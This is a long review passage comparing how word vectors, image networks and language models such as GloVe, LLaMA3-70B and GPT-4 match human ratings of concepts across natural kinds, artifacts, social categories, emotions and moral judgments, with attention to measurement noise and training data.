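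When Grand and colleagues projected words onto only one end of the scale, such as "large", instead of onto the difference between the two ends, the median correlation fell to 0.06. "Large" and "small" appear in many of the same sentences, so their vectors probably share a lot that is unrelated to size, and subtracting one from the other removes it.

The medians for four of the categories, worked out from the published correlations, don't follow the gradient:

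| Category | Number of features | Median correlation | Median without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 4 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Animals | 8 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Professions | 8 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Clothing | 5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

These medians depend heavily on the choice of features, which differs between categories. The correlations for animals run from −0.08 for loudness to 0.79 for wetness, so different features could easily move animals to the top or bottom of the ranking. Dropping gender alone lowers the median for animals from 0.48 to 0.36 and puts them behind professions.

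Comparing categories on the same feature is fairer, although it leaves few comparisons:

| Feature | Animals | Professions | First names | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Intelligence | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.65 | – |
| Danger | 0.60 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Age | – | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Wealth | – | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Language models match people better on animals than on professions for danger, but worse for gender and intelligence. With only 34 animals and 49 professions, only the gender gap is clearly too large to be chance. Even that gap has a mundane explanation. The researchers deliberately chose 20 male, 20 female and 10 unisex names, and tried to balance the professions by stereotypical gender. A wide spread on a feature makes a high correlation easier to get. Writers also use "he" or "she" to mark a plumber's gender much more often than a goat's.

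GloVe did best on mythological creatures, with a median of 0.71 over four features. It predicted their sizes (0.70) about as well as the sizes of real animals (0.67). Mythological creatures have no real sizes, so this agreement must come from stories shared by the raters and the people who wrote its training text.

Some of the low scores probably come from the scales rather than the concepts. GloVe predicted animals' size fairly well, but its predictions of their weight had a correlation of only 0.07. Large animals are usually heavy, so the vectors must contain information that would help predict weight. The weight scale probably failed because English words for weight, such as "light" and "heavy", also describe colors, rain and music.

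Disagreement among the raters explains much less. In the typical pairing, the average ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at 0.94. Dividing 0.47 by the square root of that reliability raises it only to about 0.48. Grand and colleagues divide by the reliability itself, which overcorrects, and report an adjusted median of 0.52. Fit and reliability correlated at 0.39 across the 52 pairings, so differences in reliability account for about 15% of the variation in fit.

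The researchers had already removed four pairings on which people hardly agreed: cities by temperature, cities by wealth, clothing by arousal and clothing by size. City temperatures are measurable physical facts, but people presumably disagreed about them because they didn't know the climate of 50 world cities. A feature can therefore be natural and still produce almost no agreement between people.

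### The same ratings with a larger model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested the 52 pairings again with LLaMA3-70B, a large language model trained on more than 15 trillion word pieces. Their vectors represent descriptions instead of single words. This avoids a weakness of GloVe, which has one vector for "bat" whether the word means the animal or the club. They showed the model some descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and then a new description followed by an arrow. They took the vector at that last arrow, just before the model produced its answer.

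For the feature ratings, the researchers gave the model two examples from the category, one at each extreme, and asked it to rate all the items. They built the scale by subtracting one extreme from the other, so the size scale for animals ran from an ant to a whale. The median correlation with people's ratings was 0.817, compared with 0.47 for GloVe.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Xu and colleagues correlated ranks while Grand and colleagues correlated the ratings themselves. The newer study also used a separate scale for each category, and choosing the extreme examples gives some information about the right answers. That information alone can't explain much of the improvement, because the median was still 0.795 after Xu and colleagues removed the two extreme items from each pairing.

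The improvement covered both animals and professions. With GloVe, nine of the 16 animal and profession pairings had correlations below 0.5. With LLaMA3-70B, 48 of all 52 pairings were above 0.5, and the weakest was clothing by age. At most three animal and profession pairings can therefore be at or below 0.5, so the median for each of these categories must be above it. GloVe's poor results for the intelligence of animals or the age of professions are thus due more to GloVe and its scales than to those categories. Clothing by age is an odd exception to the improvement, because GloVe had reached 0.56 on it.

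### Where the larger model goes wrong

The same model also did well at judging similarity. Xu and colleagues tested it on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for strict similarity. Dog and bone should get a low rating because they are related but not alike. The model's similarity scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, a widely used set of single-word vectors.

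On the odd-one-out choices for THINGS objects, the model matched people 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText and a noise ceiling of 67.7%. The people saw photographs and the model had only text, yet it scored almost the same as one version of the image network ResNet-50, which matched people on 52.8% of those choices.

The errors were most common when people had chosen by color. Text gives a model little evidence for grouping a lemon with a yellow raincoat, since writers seldom mention that lemons are yellow. Texture and shape also led to errors, but the model's vectors predicted fairly well whether an object was related to animals, food or transportation. Image networks such as VGG-16, by contrast, relied too heavily on appearance.

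This pattern does not follow the gradient. The text model represented both animals and vehicles well, although animals are natural and vehicles are man-made. It represented color badly, and color is a physical property of both natural and man-made things. For concrete objects, then, the model's agreement with people depended more on which property people were using than on what kind of object they were judging.

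Xu and colleagues also tested category membership with 962 objects from 23 categories. They assigned each object to the category whose members had the nearest average vector, leaving the object itself out of the average. This matched the human label for 90.6% of objects, compared with 77.9% for FastText. The vectors broadly separated natural things from man-made ones, but processed food was close to natural things, and human body parts were closer to man-made objects than animals were. Earlier research had found similar patterns in people's judgments.

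Given 24 examples, LLaMA3-70B supplied the right word for 89% of the descriptions of THINGS objects, but 72% of the descriptions of a larger set of concepts that included verbs and abstract nouns. Xu and colleagues point out that words such as "have" and "make" are hard to describe precisely. People might also struggle to guess "have" from its dictionary definition, so the drop doesn't show that the model agrees less with people about abstract concepts.

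### Birds at the bottom

The most direct comparison between natural kinds and social categories uses similarity ratings that Richie and Bhatia collected for eight categories: furniture, clothing, birds, vegetables, sports, vehicles, fruits and professions. They assigned each of 365 Americans to one category of about 20 to 30 words, and each participant rated pairs within it, such as two birds or two professions. Professions are clearly a social category, and sports arguably are too, since tennis wouldn't exist without people who follow its rules.

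Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, compared these ratings with GloVe vectors learned from news and Wikipedia. They also tested whether a smaller set of GloVe's 300 numbers would match people better, in three steps:

1. They removed each number in turn and noted how much the match with people's ratings got worse.
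2. They ranked the numbers by how much each removal had hurt.
3. Starting from nothing, they put the numbers back in order of importance and kept the set with the best match.

For a fair test, they set aside all the ratings that involved one word, chose the numbers using the remaining ratings, and predicted the ones they had set aside. They repeated this for every word. The table gives the average rank correlations.

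| Category | Kind | All 300 numbers | Selected numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Artifact | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Furniture | Artifact | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Professions | Social | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Sports | Social | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Fruit | Living | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Clothing | Artifact | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Vegetables | Living | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Birds | Living | 0.20 | 0.37 |

These results are nearly the reverse of what the gradient predicts. With all 300 numbers, the three living categories average 0.29, the two social ones 0.43 and the three artifact ones 0.50. Selecting numbers raises all three averages without changing their order. Birds, which seem like a textbook case of a category whose features tend to occur together, score lowest both with all the numbers and with the selected ones.

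Noise in the human ratings can't explain the gap between birds and vehicles on its own. If GloVe's true agreement with people were the same for both, noise could lower the observed correlation from 0.66 for vehicles to 0.20 for birds only if the reliability of the bird ratings were at most (0.20/0.66)², or about 0.09. No model could then correlate with the bird ratings above about 0.30, but the selected numbers reached 0.37.

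A difference in spread is a more plausible explanation. A bicycle and a submarine differ in many ways that people write about, whereas two small songbirds differ mainly in color, shape and voice. A model can therefore score well on vehicles by making coarse distinctions, as models could on the animal photographs, which mixed primates with sea creatures. Some bird names, such as "turkey" and "swallow", also have other meanings, and GloVe represents all of a word's meanings with one vector. These explanations make the low score for birds weaker evidence against the gradient, but not evidence for it.

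Furniture was the worst category for the image network VGG but is the second best for GloVe, which learns from text. Photographs show whether a chair is wicker or steel, which matters little to most people, while text describes what chairs and tables are for. The order of the categories may therefore depend on whether a network learns from pictures or words, rather than on the structure of the categories themselves.

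The selected numbers also differed greatly between categories. None of the 300 was kept in seven or more of the eight categories, and 220 were kept in three or fewer. The numbers kept for professions best predicted how words relate to thought, emotion and social life, while those kept for fruit or vegetables best predicted taste. This suggests that people compare professions by social properties and foods by taste, and that GloVe contains some information about both. There was no sign of a shared basis for comparing living things.

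### GPT-4 on birds, tools and professions

Newer models do better on average, but the order of the categories still doesn't follow the gradient from natural kinds to social categories. De Deyne (2024), in *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models*, summarizes a test in which Han, Ransom and colleagues compared GPT-4's similarity ratings with people's. The correlation was above 0.60 for two groups of artifacts, vehicles and weapons. It was between 0.38 and 0.60 for birds, fish, reptiles and insects, as well as for professions, sports, clothing and tools. De Deyne's summary puts mammals in both ranges, so their position is unclear.

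The main experiments in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han et al., 2023) tested whether GPT-4 extends hidden properties from one thing to another as people do. People told that cats have sesamoid bones, for instance, are more willing to conclude that lions have them than that giraffes do. The experiments used 24 mammals, 24 birds and 24 vehicles, so they included artifacts but no social categories.

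GPT-4 reproduced nearly all of the patterns in people's answers, but it missed one in which more evidence weakens a conclusion. People who are told that flies have some property think bees may well have it too. They become less confident about bees if they are told that orangutans also have it, because the property is then evidently not special to insects. GPT-4's mistake concerns how to use the boundary of a biological group, so good similarity judgments about animals don't guarantee humanlike reasoning about them.

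### Abstract words and unrelated words

De Deyne tested GPT-4 on 100 sets of three words from concrete categories, such as fruits and vehicles, and 100 sets from abstract ones, such as emotions and sciences. Forty people had judged each group, choosing the most closely related pair in every set. A third group contained words chosen at random, such as "hyena", "radish" and "somersault".

GPT-4 rated the pairs on a scale from 0 to 20. The first version of the task presented all three words together, and the others presented one pair at a time. The table shows the correlations between GPT-4's ratings and people's choices.

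| What GPT-4 rated | Abstract categories | Concrete categories | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness, three words together | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Relatedness, one pair at a time | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Similarity, one pair at a time | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Concrete words did slightly better than abstract ones in the first version and worse in the other two, so the direction of the difference depends on the version. The concrete sets also mix living things with artifacts, so they can't be used to compare those two.

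Older word models lacked information about appearance for concrete words and about emotion for abstract words. In earlier work that De Deyne describes, adding visual features from an image network raised the correlation for concrete words from 0.64 to 0.75, and adding information about emotion raised it for abstract words from 0.62 to 0.74. The models started at about the same level for both kinds of word and improved by about the same amount, so neither kind was harder overall.

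The high scores for random words are more surprising. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that any two things are alike in endless ways, so calling them similar means little unless someone specifies how. Yet people's choices about hyenas, radishes and somersaults were highly consistent, with a correlation above 0.90 between two halves of the participants, and GPT-4 predicted them well. Random words don't form a natural kind or any other sensible category, so people can agree about similarity, and a model can match them, even when the things compared don't belong to a real group.

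### Politicians and the missing disagreement

All of these comparisons use averages over many people, which can hide how much people disagree, and the gradient is partly about that disagreement. Suppose 90% of people give the same answer to a question about birds and 60% give the same answer to a question about politicians. A model that always gives the majority's answer will agree with the majority on both questions, but it will match 90% of individuals on birds and only 60% on politicians, and it won't reproduce any of the disagreement.

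Murthy and colleagues examined this disagreement by giving language models the finch-and-penguin questions about animals and politicians. They tested five pairs of open models, with about 7 billion weights per model. One model in each pair had more *preference training*, which adjusts a model toward answers that people or other AI models rate more highly. To simulate a population, the researchers described 1,800 different people to each model by race, gender, age, hometown and job. They also tried raising the models' *temperature*, which makes the choice of words more random.

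Real people held more versions of the politician concepts than of the animal concepts, but the simulated populations' estimated diversity was about the same for both or slightly lower for politicians, with a few exceptions. Only a few of the models without preference training were as diverse as people. Preference training lowered the estimated chance that a population held more than one version of a concept by about 0.08 on average.

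The researchers suggest that preference training may particularly target political subjects, because language about them is more often extreme or emotional. That may be part of the reason, but it can't explain why the difference between animals and politicians was also mostly absent in models without that training. The descriptions of the simulated people may matter more. They included a hometown and an occupation but no political party, which most researchers would want to know first when predicting how an American compares politicians.

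The simulated people agreed with one another about as often as real people did, or less often, by the same measure that gave the puzzling figure of 50%. Their answers rarely formed clusters, though, so most of the variation looks like noise around a single shared view. Across the study's two tasks, putting unrelated or scrambled sentences before the question increased the diversity of answers more than describing a person did, so the variation probably has little to do with differences between people's concepts.

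These results don't show whether language models match people less well on politicians than on animals. The experiment compared how many versions of each concept the two populations held, and a model with only one version could still give the most common human answer to every question. The models were also very small by current standards, and larger ones may simulate differences between people better.

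In the other task, people and models chose the color they associated with each of 199 words, and again no model's answers were as diverse as people's. For "tomato", both mostly chose red. For an abstract word such as "optimism", people chose a wide range of colors, while the models chose only a few.

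## How well do language models match people on social and evaluative concepts?

Language models match people very closely when rating how good or bad a word's meaning is, but much less closely when rating how much it involves bodily movement. This conflicts with the folk-biology gradient, which would place evaluative judgments among the weakest matches. Models have also reproduced people's average moral judgments almost perfectly. But a model can get some of these high scores just by telling good things from bad ones, and the people it agrees with come mostly from a few English-speaking groups.

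### Thousands of words, rated by people and models

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini with two published collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people from the University of Glasgow community rated 5,553 English words, with about 33 people rating each word. The comparison used seven of the scales: valence (how good or bad), arousal (how exciting or calming), dominance (how much in control the word makes a person feel), size, gender, concreteness and imageability. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people online rated how much they experience things through each of six senses and through movements of five body parts. The two collections share 4,442 words.

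The models got nearly the same instructions as the people, but when asked how much they experienced something through the senses or the body, they kept replying that they have no body. The researchers therefore asked how much "human beings" experience it, so the models were predicting people's ratings rather than reporting their own experiences.

The table shows rank correlations with the average Glasgow ratings. The last column compares those ratings with a second published set of human ratings of the same property.

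| Property | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Second set of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | – | 0.91 | 0.89 |

GPT-4's valence ratings matched the Glasgow ratings as closely as those of another group of people did. The correlations for Gemini (0.87) and PaLM (0.78) were lower. The lower scores for arousal and dominance partly reflect disagreement between people, since the two sets of human arousal ratings correlate at 0.62. But GPT-4's correlation with the second set of arousal ratings was only 0.43, so its apparent success on arousal depends on which human ratings it is compared with.

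Agreement was weaker for the senses and weaker still for movement. The researchers also compared each model with individual people, and checked whether it matched them less well than they matched each other. GPT-4 showed no sign of doing worse on any of the seven Glasgow scales, but it did worse on two of the six senses and three of the five body parts. The other three models did worse on every sense and every body part. (A model has an advantage in this test, because its ratings contain less random noise than a second person's.)

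These results compare properties of words, not kinds of concept. People rated the valence of both "flower" and "justice", so the results don't show that models match people better on justice than on flowers. They do show that models match people about as well on valence as on any other property, and valence, or how good or bad something is, is what makes a concept evaluative. Xu, Peng and colleagues also found no reliable overall link between how concrete a word is and how well the models matched people on it. If people disagree more about abstract words, as some human evidence suggests, that didn't make these models noticeably worse at predicting the average rating.

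### What training on images changed

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for properties that correlate with visibility in people's ratings. For concreteness, GPT-4's correlation with people's ratings was 0.93, compared with 0.71 for GPT-3.5. For valence, which has little to do with sight, the correlation barely changed. How closely a property is tied to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Agreement with people about touch also improved, perhaps because a picture of silk or gravel shows something about how it feels.

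Images may not account for all of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is also newer and differs in ways OpenAI has not published, and nobody outside the company can vary the images while keeping everything else the same.

The researchers also treated each word's ratings as a short vector and compared whole tables of similarities between words. For the two GPT models together, the match with individual people was about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, and 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was about 0.24 lower for the senses and 0.22 lower for movement. The models were therefore consistently weaker on movement, but how much weaker they were on the senses depended heavily on the model.

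### Words that children learn early

*How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026), a study from the University of Osaka, tested four models on 695 English words that young children learn early. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 each rated every word ten times on 21 features. One feature was *socialness*, or how relevant a word is to social life, which is high for words like "friend", "police" and "share".

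All four models did best on concreteness, imageability and how easily the body can interact with a thing, with correlations with people's ratings above 0.82. They did badly on arousal (below 0.45) and on iconicity, which is how much a word sounds like what it means, as "zigzag" does. Hagihara and Miyazawa sorted the features into four groups by how closely the models' ratings resembled people's. They considered the correlations, the spread of the ratings, and how the ratings related to the age at which children learn the words. Socialness and valence were in the second-best group, along with touch. The worst group included dominance, sensations inside the body, and movements of the head, mouth, torso and legs.

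Social and evaluative properties again did better than most bodily ones, but not best. "Bodily" also seems too broad a label, since how easily a person can handle a thing ranked near the top and how much it involves the torso ranked at the bottom. People often write about picking things up but rarely mention their torsos.

The study also allows a rough comparison between kinds of concept, because it separated nouns, most of which name things, from a mixed category that contained people ("grandma"), social routines ("hello") and sound effects ("moo"). Averaged over the features, the models' correlations with people were about 0.04 higher for the mixed category than for nouns, which is too small a difference to mean much. For the mixed category, however, the spread of the models' ratings over the scale differed more from people's. The correlations show no sign that models do much worse on social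 concepts, but the mixed category is a poor stand-in for these because it also includes sound effects.

Children learn words associated with babies earlier, and GPT-4o's ratings of that association correlated more strongly with the age of learning (−0.52) than people's ratings did (−0.29). Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that the human ratings may be noisier. For noise to explain the whole difference, the reliability of the human ratings would have to be about (0.29/0.52)², or 0.31, which seems low for a feature on which the models' ratings matched people's fairly well.

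### Moral judgments and the good-or-bad shortcut

The highest correlations come from moral judgments. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5 rated 464 actions, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.95. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 30 of those actions and 374 Americans, using a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama trained further on about ten million responses from psychology experiments. The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.97 and 0.99.

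These numbers are less impressive than they look, because none of the actions had an average rating near neutral. People gave each of the 16 good actions an average of at least 2.4 and each of the 14 bad ones an average below −1.9. A crude rule that scored every good action +1 and every bad one −1 would have a correlation of 0.99 with the published averages, as high as that of the best model.

A harder test is whether a model agrees with people about which good actions are better and which bad ones are worse. From the same averages, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people is about 0.56 within the bad actions and −0.09 within the good ones. With only 16 good actions, the true correlation for them could be modestly positive, but not close to 0.99. Noise in the human averages can't explain much of the drop, because roughly 190 people rated each action.

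Schröder and colleagues also made the test harder by changing a word or two in each description so that its meaning changed a lot. The other half of the participants rated these new versions.

| Change | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
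| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |

On the new versions, the correlations between the models' ratings and people's ratings fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and new versions of the actions had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people's ratings. The researchers conclude that the models respond to similar wording rather than similar meaning.

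That conclusion may not apply to current models, because all four models tested are weak by today's standards. A newer one would probably distinguish shaming from shaving. Some of the new descriptions are also very odd, such as one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. But the test shows that a near-perfect correlation on clear cases guarantees little about less familiar ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that models mirror people's preferences when there is little ambiguity, but show uncertainty or exaggerated biases in complex situations.

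### Do models have more than one scale for social groups?

The same objection applies to the high scores for valence. A model could correctly rate "nurse" and "puppy" as good and "cancer" and "betrayal" as bad, and still place "nurse" closer to "puppy" than to "doctor".

Stereotypes are a useful test because psychologists usually describe them with two scales, *warmth* (how friendly and trustworthy a group seems) and *competence* (how able and assertive it seems). Americans tend to see rich people as competent but cold, and children as warm but not competent. If a model had only a general sense of good and bad, it would tend to rate the same groups high on both scales.

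In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), six models rated 34 regional identities for warmth and competence. The correlation between the two ratings was negative for every model, from −0.16 for GPT-5.4 to −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and was statistically significant for all but GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that the models don't rate identities on a single scale from bad to good, and it resembles people's stereotypes, which often combine a compliment with an insult. It is weaker evidence that the models agree with people, because two sets of ratings can both show this trade-off and still disagree about which regions are warm.

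Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) report in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* that Americans rate nurses and doctors as similarly warm and similarly competent. But when people list the traits that come to mind, they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. A comparison between models and people that used only these ratings would miss this difference.

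Nicolas and Caliskan looked for the same kind of structure in GPT-3.5 by having it list the characteristics that American culture associates with a large sample of social categories. They scored the lists using dictionaries of words for warmth and competence. Engineers and musicians scored as about equally competent, but a larger share of the words for engineers concerned competence. Across the categories, how competent a group seemed explained only about 6% of the variation in how often competence came up. Both measures helped to predict people's own stereotypes, so the additional structure in the model's lists at least partly matched the structure of those stereotypes.

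But models don't necessarily agree with one another about stereotypes. GPT-3.5 associated the most warmth with typically White American surnames and the least with typically Asian ones. The order was reversed for SBERT, an older model that the researchers scored by finding the words whose vectors were closest to each name's. At most one of these orders can match American opinion, though SBERT's differences weren't statistically significant.

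Larger, more similar models agree much better. Wu, Li and Xue, in *SCoUT*, gave models pairs drawn from 98 social groups and had them choose the warmer or more competent group in each pair, repeating each comparison ten times. The researchers then estimated a score u and a spread σ for every group, such that

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. For example, if nurses score 1 point higher than bankers on warmth and both have a spread of 0.5, the formula gives 1/√0.5, or about 1.41. The model should then choose nurses about 92% of the time. When the models reasoned before answering, the rankings from five of them correlated at an average of 0.92 for warmth and 0.97 for competence.

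Wu and colleagues also found that asking for ratings directly gives much coarser answers. More than a third of the groups received the same warmth score. A model could therefore appear to miss people's finer distinctions on a rating task, even though it can distinguish the same groups when comparing them in pairs.

Agreement between models doesn't show that they match people, since five models could share the same mistaken idea of what people think. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports one direct comparison with people. In their answers to survey questions, both people and models expressed more negative stereotypes of these groups, so they agree at least on the direction. There is less evidence that models match people on social groups than on valence or clear moral cases.

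### Emotions with sharper edges

*Too Categorical to be Human* examines the structure of emotion concepts using 270 everyday situations, each paired with one of 15 emotions, such as guilt. Seventy-two Americans and eight models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 17 questions about the situations on a scale from 1 to 11. The questions covered matters such as pleasantness and effort. Each situation is therefore a point with 17 coordinates, and each emotion is a cloud of about 18 points.

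The broad arrangement of emotions was similar for people and models. Both used up to six underlying dimensions, so the models distinguished emotions by more than pleasantness. But the models' ratings of the same emotion were closer together than people's, and their ratings of different emotions were further apart. A simple classifier trained to identify the emotion from the 17 ratings scored between 0.63 and 0.80 for the models and 0.26 for people, on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.07. When choosing between two emotions, it was 94% to 97% accurate for the models and 76% accurate for people.

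Noise in the human ratings must account for part of that gap. Seventy-two people rating 30 situations each would have produced eight ratings per situation, but an average of only 3.7 remained after the researchers removed low-quality responses. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.441, which implies a correlation of about 0.18 between two individual raters. No model could correlate with these averages at more than √0.441, or about 0.66.

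The design also makes people look less consistent than they are. Different people rated different situations, while a model rated all of them, so two situations involving guilt can get very different human ratings because their raters use the scale differently. These personal differences are real. When the researchers split each person's situations in half, the person's way of rating correlated at 0.66 between the halves.

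The researchers report that their main results remain after controlling for sampling noise. The data are also much more reliable for whole emotions than for single situations, with a correlation of 0.911 between average profiles from two halves of the participants. So the models probably do treat guilt as more uniform than people do, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

Another result supports this. The researchers asked people and models which of the 17 questions best separated two emotions, and compared the answers with the ratings. The correlation was 0.55 for the most consistent model and 0.06 for people. The models' emotion concepts follow something like a definition, while people apparently can't say what distinguishes their own emotion concepts from one another.

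When the researchers left the emotion's name out of the question, the models connected the situation with a different emotion 47% of the time. Their ratings still formed more distinct clusters than those of people who had seen the name, so naming the emotion doesn't explain the models' distinct clusters either. A model can share the general layout of human emotions but draw the boundaries between them too sharply, and a correlation on valence would not reveal this.

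### Which people do the models match?

The average human ratings in these studies come from particular groups of people. The Glasgow raters were 21.7 years old on average, and 599 of the 829 were women. GPT-4's correlation of 0.93 for valence therefore mainly reflects agreement with young women in the community of one British university. The participants in the moral and emotion studies were Americans who had signed up for online research.

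This may not matter much for clear moral cases within the United States. Schröder and colleagues note that the earlier correlation of 0.95 held across ages and genders. They also describe a later study in which GPT-4o agreed well with people across cultures.

Language models match people less well in comparisons with international surveys. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that the models it tested had little success matching moral views around the world. The models treated most topics as more acceptable, and as less disputed between countries, than the survey answers did. Their responses were fairly liberal and resembled views common in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Neither larger models nor models trained on several languages did clearly better. A 2025 review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, also finds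 that models match human moral standards in various scenarios but diverge significantly across cultures.

Correlations can hide this kind of failure. Suppose people in country A rate the acceptability of theft, drinking, divorce and giving to charity at 1, 7, 8 and 10 out of 10, and people in country B rate them at 1, 2, 4 and 10. A model that gives 1, 8, 9 and 10 for both countries has a perfect rank correlation of 1 in each, because it puts the four in the right order, but its rating for drinking in country B is six points too high. The ordinary correlation is lower for B (0.69) than for A (0.99), but someone who saw only the figure for B might still take it as decent agreement.

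Separate results for each country are therefore essential, and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) is designed to provide them. It compares models' moral scores with answers to the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey, partly because earlier work found that models often have a Western bias by default. Surveys like these cover contested subjects, on which countries differ much more than on whether it is wrong to shake a baby.

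Telling a model to answer as someone from another country may not help it match people's concepts. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, adding a nationality to the instructions left the structure of the models' emotion concepts essentially unchanged. Adding personality descriptions loosened the clusters of emotion concepts, but the descriptions that loosened them most also made the models' ratings less like people's. All the human participants were American, so the study can't show whether people of the other nationalities would have answered differently.

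A model can also match the average human rating without closely matching individual raters. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2026) extended the group's earlier work on 67 words for people, animals and objects to newer models. GPT-5-mini's similarity ratings correlated at 0.776 with the average of the eight human raters. But the models matched individual raters only moderately, and none adequately reproduced the differences between raters, even though the researchers assigned the models a new identity, such as "Ms. Olson", for each run.

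A model can predict the average answer to a moral question perfectly and still predict an individual's answer poorly. The Americans who rated the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners gave it an average of −1.35, but their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale spanning eight points. A model that answered −1.35 would typically have missed an individual's rating by about three points.

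## What besides the kind of concept could explain the differences?

Training data can decide which kind of concept a model appears to match best. In one experiment, the choice of training text determined whether word vectors agreed with people more about animals or about vehicles. Training method, the choice of items and noise in the human data also change the scores, but there is less evidence that they affect some kinds of concept more than others, as they would have to do to explain the differences. For example, a better training method that raised every score by the same amount wouldn't explain why VGG matches people better on cars than on furniture.

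### A thousand classes, 120 of them dogs

The standard 1,000 classes of ImageNet include 120 dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organizers of an annual contest replaced 90 other classes with dog breeds in 2012 to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so if the dog classes are of average size, roughly 150,000 show dogs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) counts only three classes of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

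*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) found faces in about 17% of the photographs. The share ranged from 97.5% for pictures of bridegrooms to 0.1% for those of the rock beauty, a saltwater fish. People often appear in pictures of clothes and musical instruments but seldom in pictures of birds and insects. But training on these labels doesn't reward a network for telling whether a woman with a violin is a teacher or a pupil, because the network only has to identify the violin.

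This could explain why networks trained on ImageNet do well on animals and badly on royal and sports objects. However, learning to tell a beagle from a basset hound is different from learning that a monkey is more like a bear than a bird. VGG-16 was trained on all those dogs, and Jozwik and colleagues still found no clear cluster of nonhuman animals in its last layer. A proper test would train two copies of a network, one with the usual share of animal images and one with far fewer. Jozwik's and Peterson's teams compared networks that already existed, so their results can't settle whether the share of animals explains the difference.

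The labels are also unreliable, for both living things and artifacts. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) examined the class "tiger cat", which is meant for striped house cats but also contains wild cats and tigers. A caption-trained network labeled 24% of the class's training pictures as tigers and only 7% as tiger cats. The same network did little better than chance at telling apart "laptop" and "notebook", which are separate classes. Kisel and colleagues also ask whether having so many dog breeds reflects human experience as a whole or the perspective of dog owners.

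### The same words, learned from different text

Word vectors take little compute to train, which makes it much easier to vary the training data. In *Context Matters* (2019), Iordan and colleagues trained one set of vectors on Wikipedia articles about nature, another on articles about transportation and a third on all of Wikipedia. The two specialized collections had more than 50 million words each. Forty-four people rated the similarity of ten animals and 49 people rated ten vehicles, which gives 45 pairs in each domain. The table shows how well the vectors' similarities correlated with those ratings.

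| Training text | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Nature articles | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Transportation articles | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| All of Wikipedia | 0.15 | 0.64 |

Using only the nature articles gives higher agreement for living things, as the folk-biology gradient predicts, but using all of Wikipedia reverses the result by a wide margin. When each domain has its own text, the correlations are nearly identical, at 0.711 and 0.710.

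With 45 pairs, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value between about 0.53 and 0.83, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.58 could easily be due to chance. The drop for animals from 0.71 to 0.15 is far too large to be due to chance.

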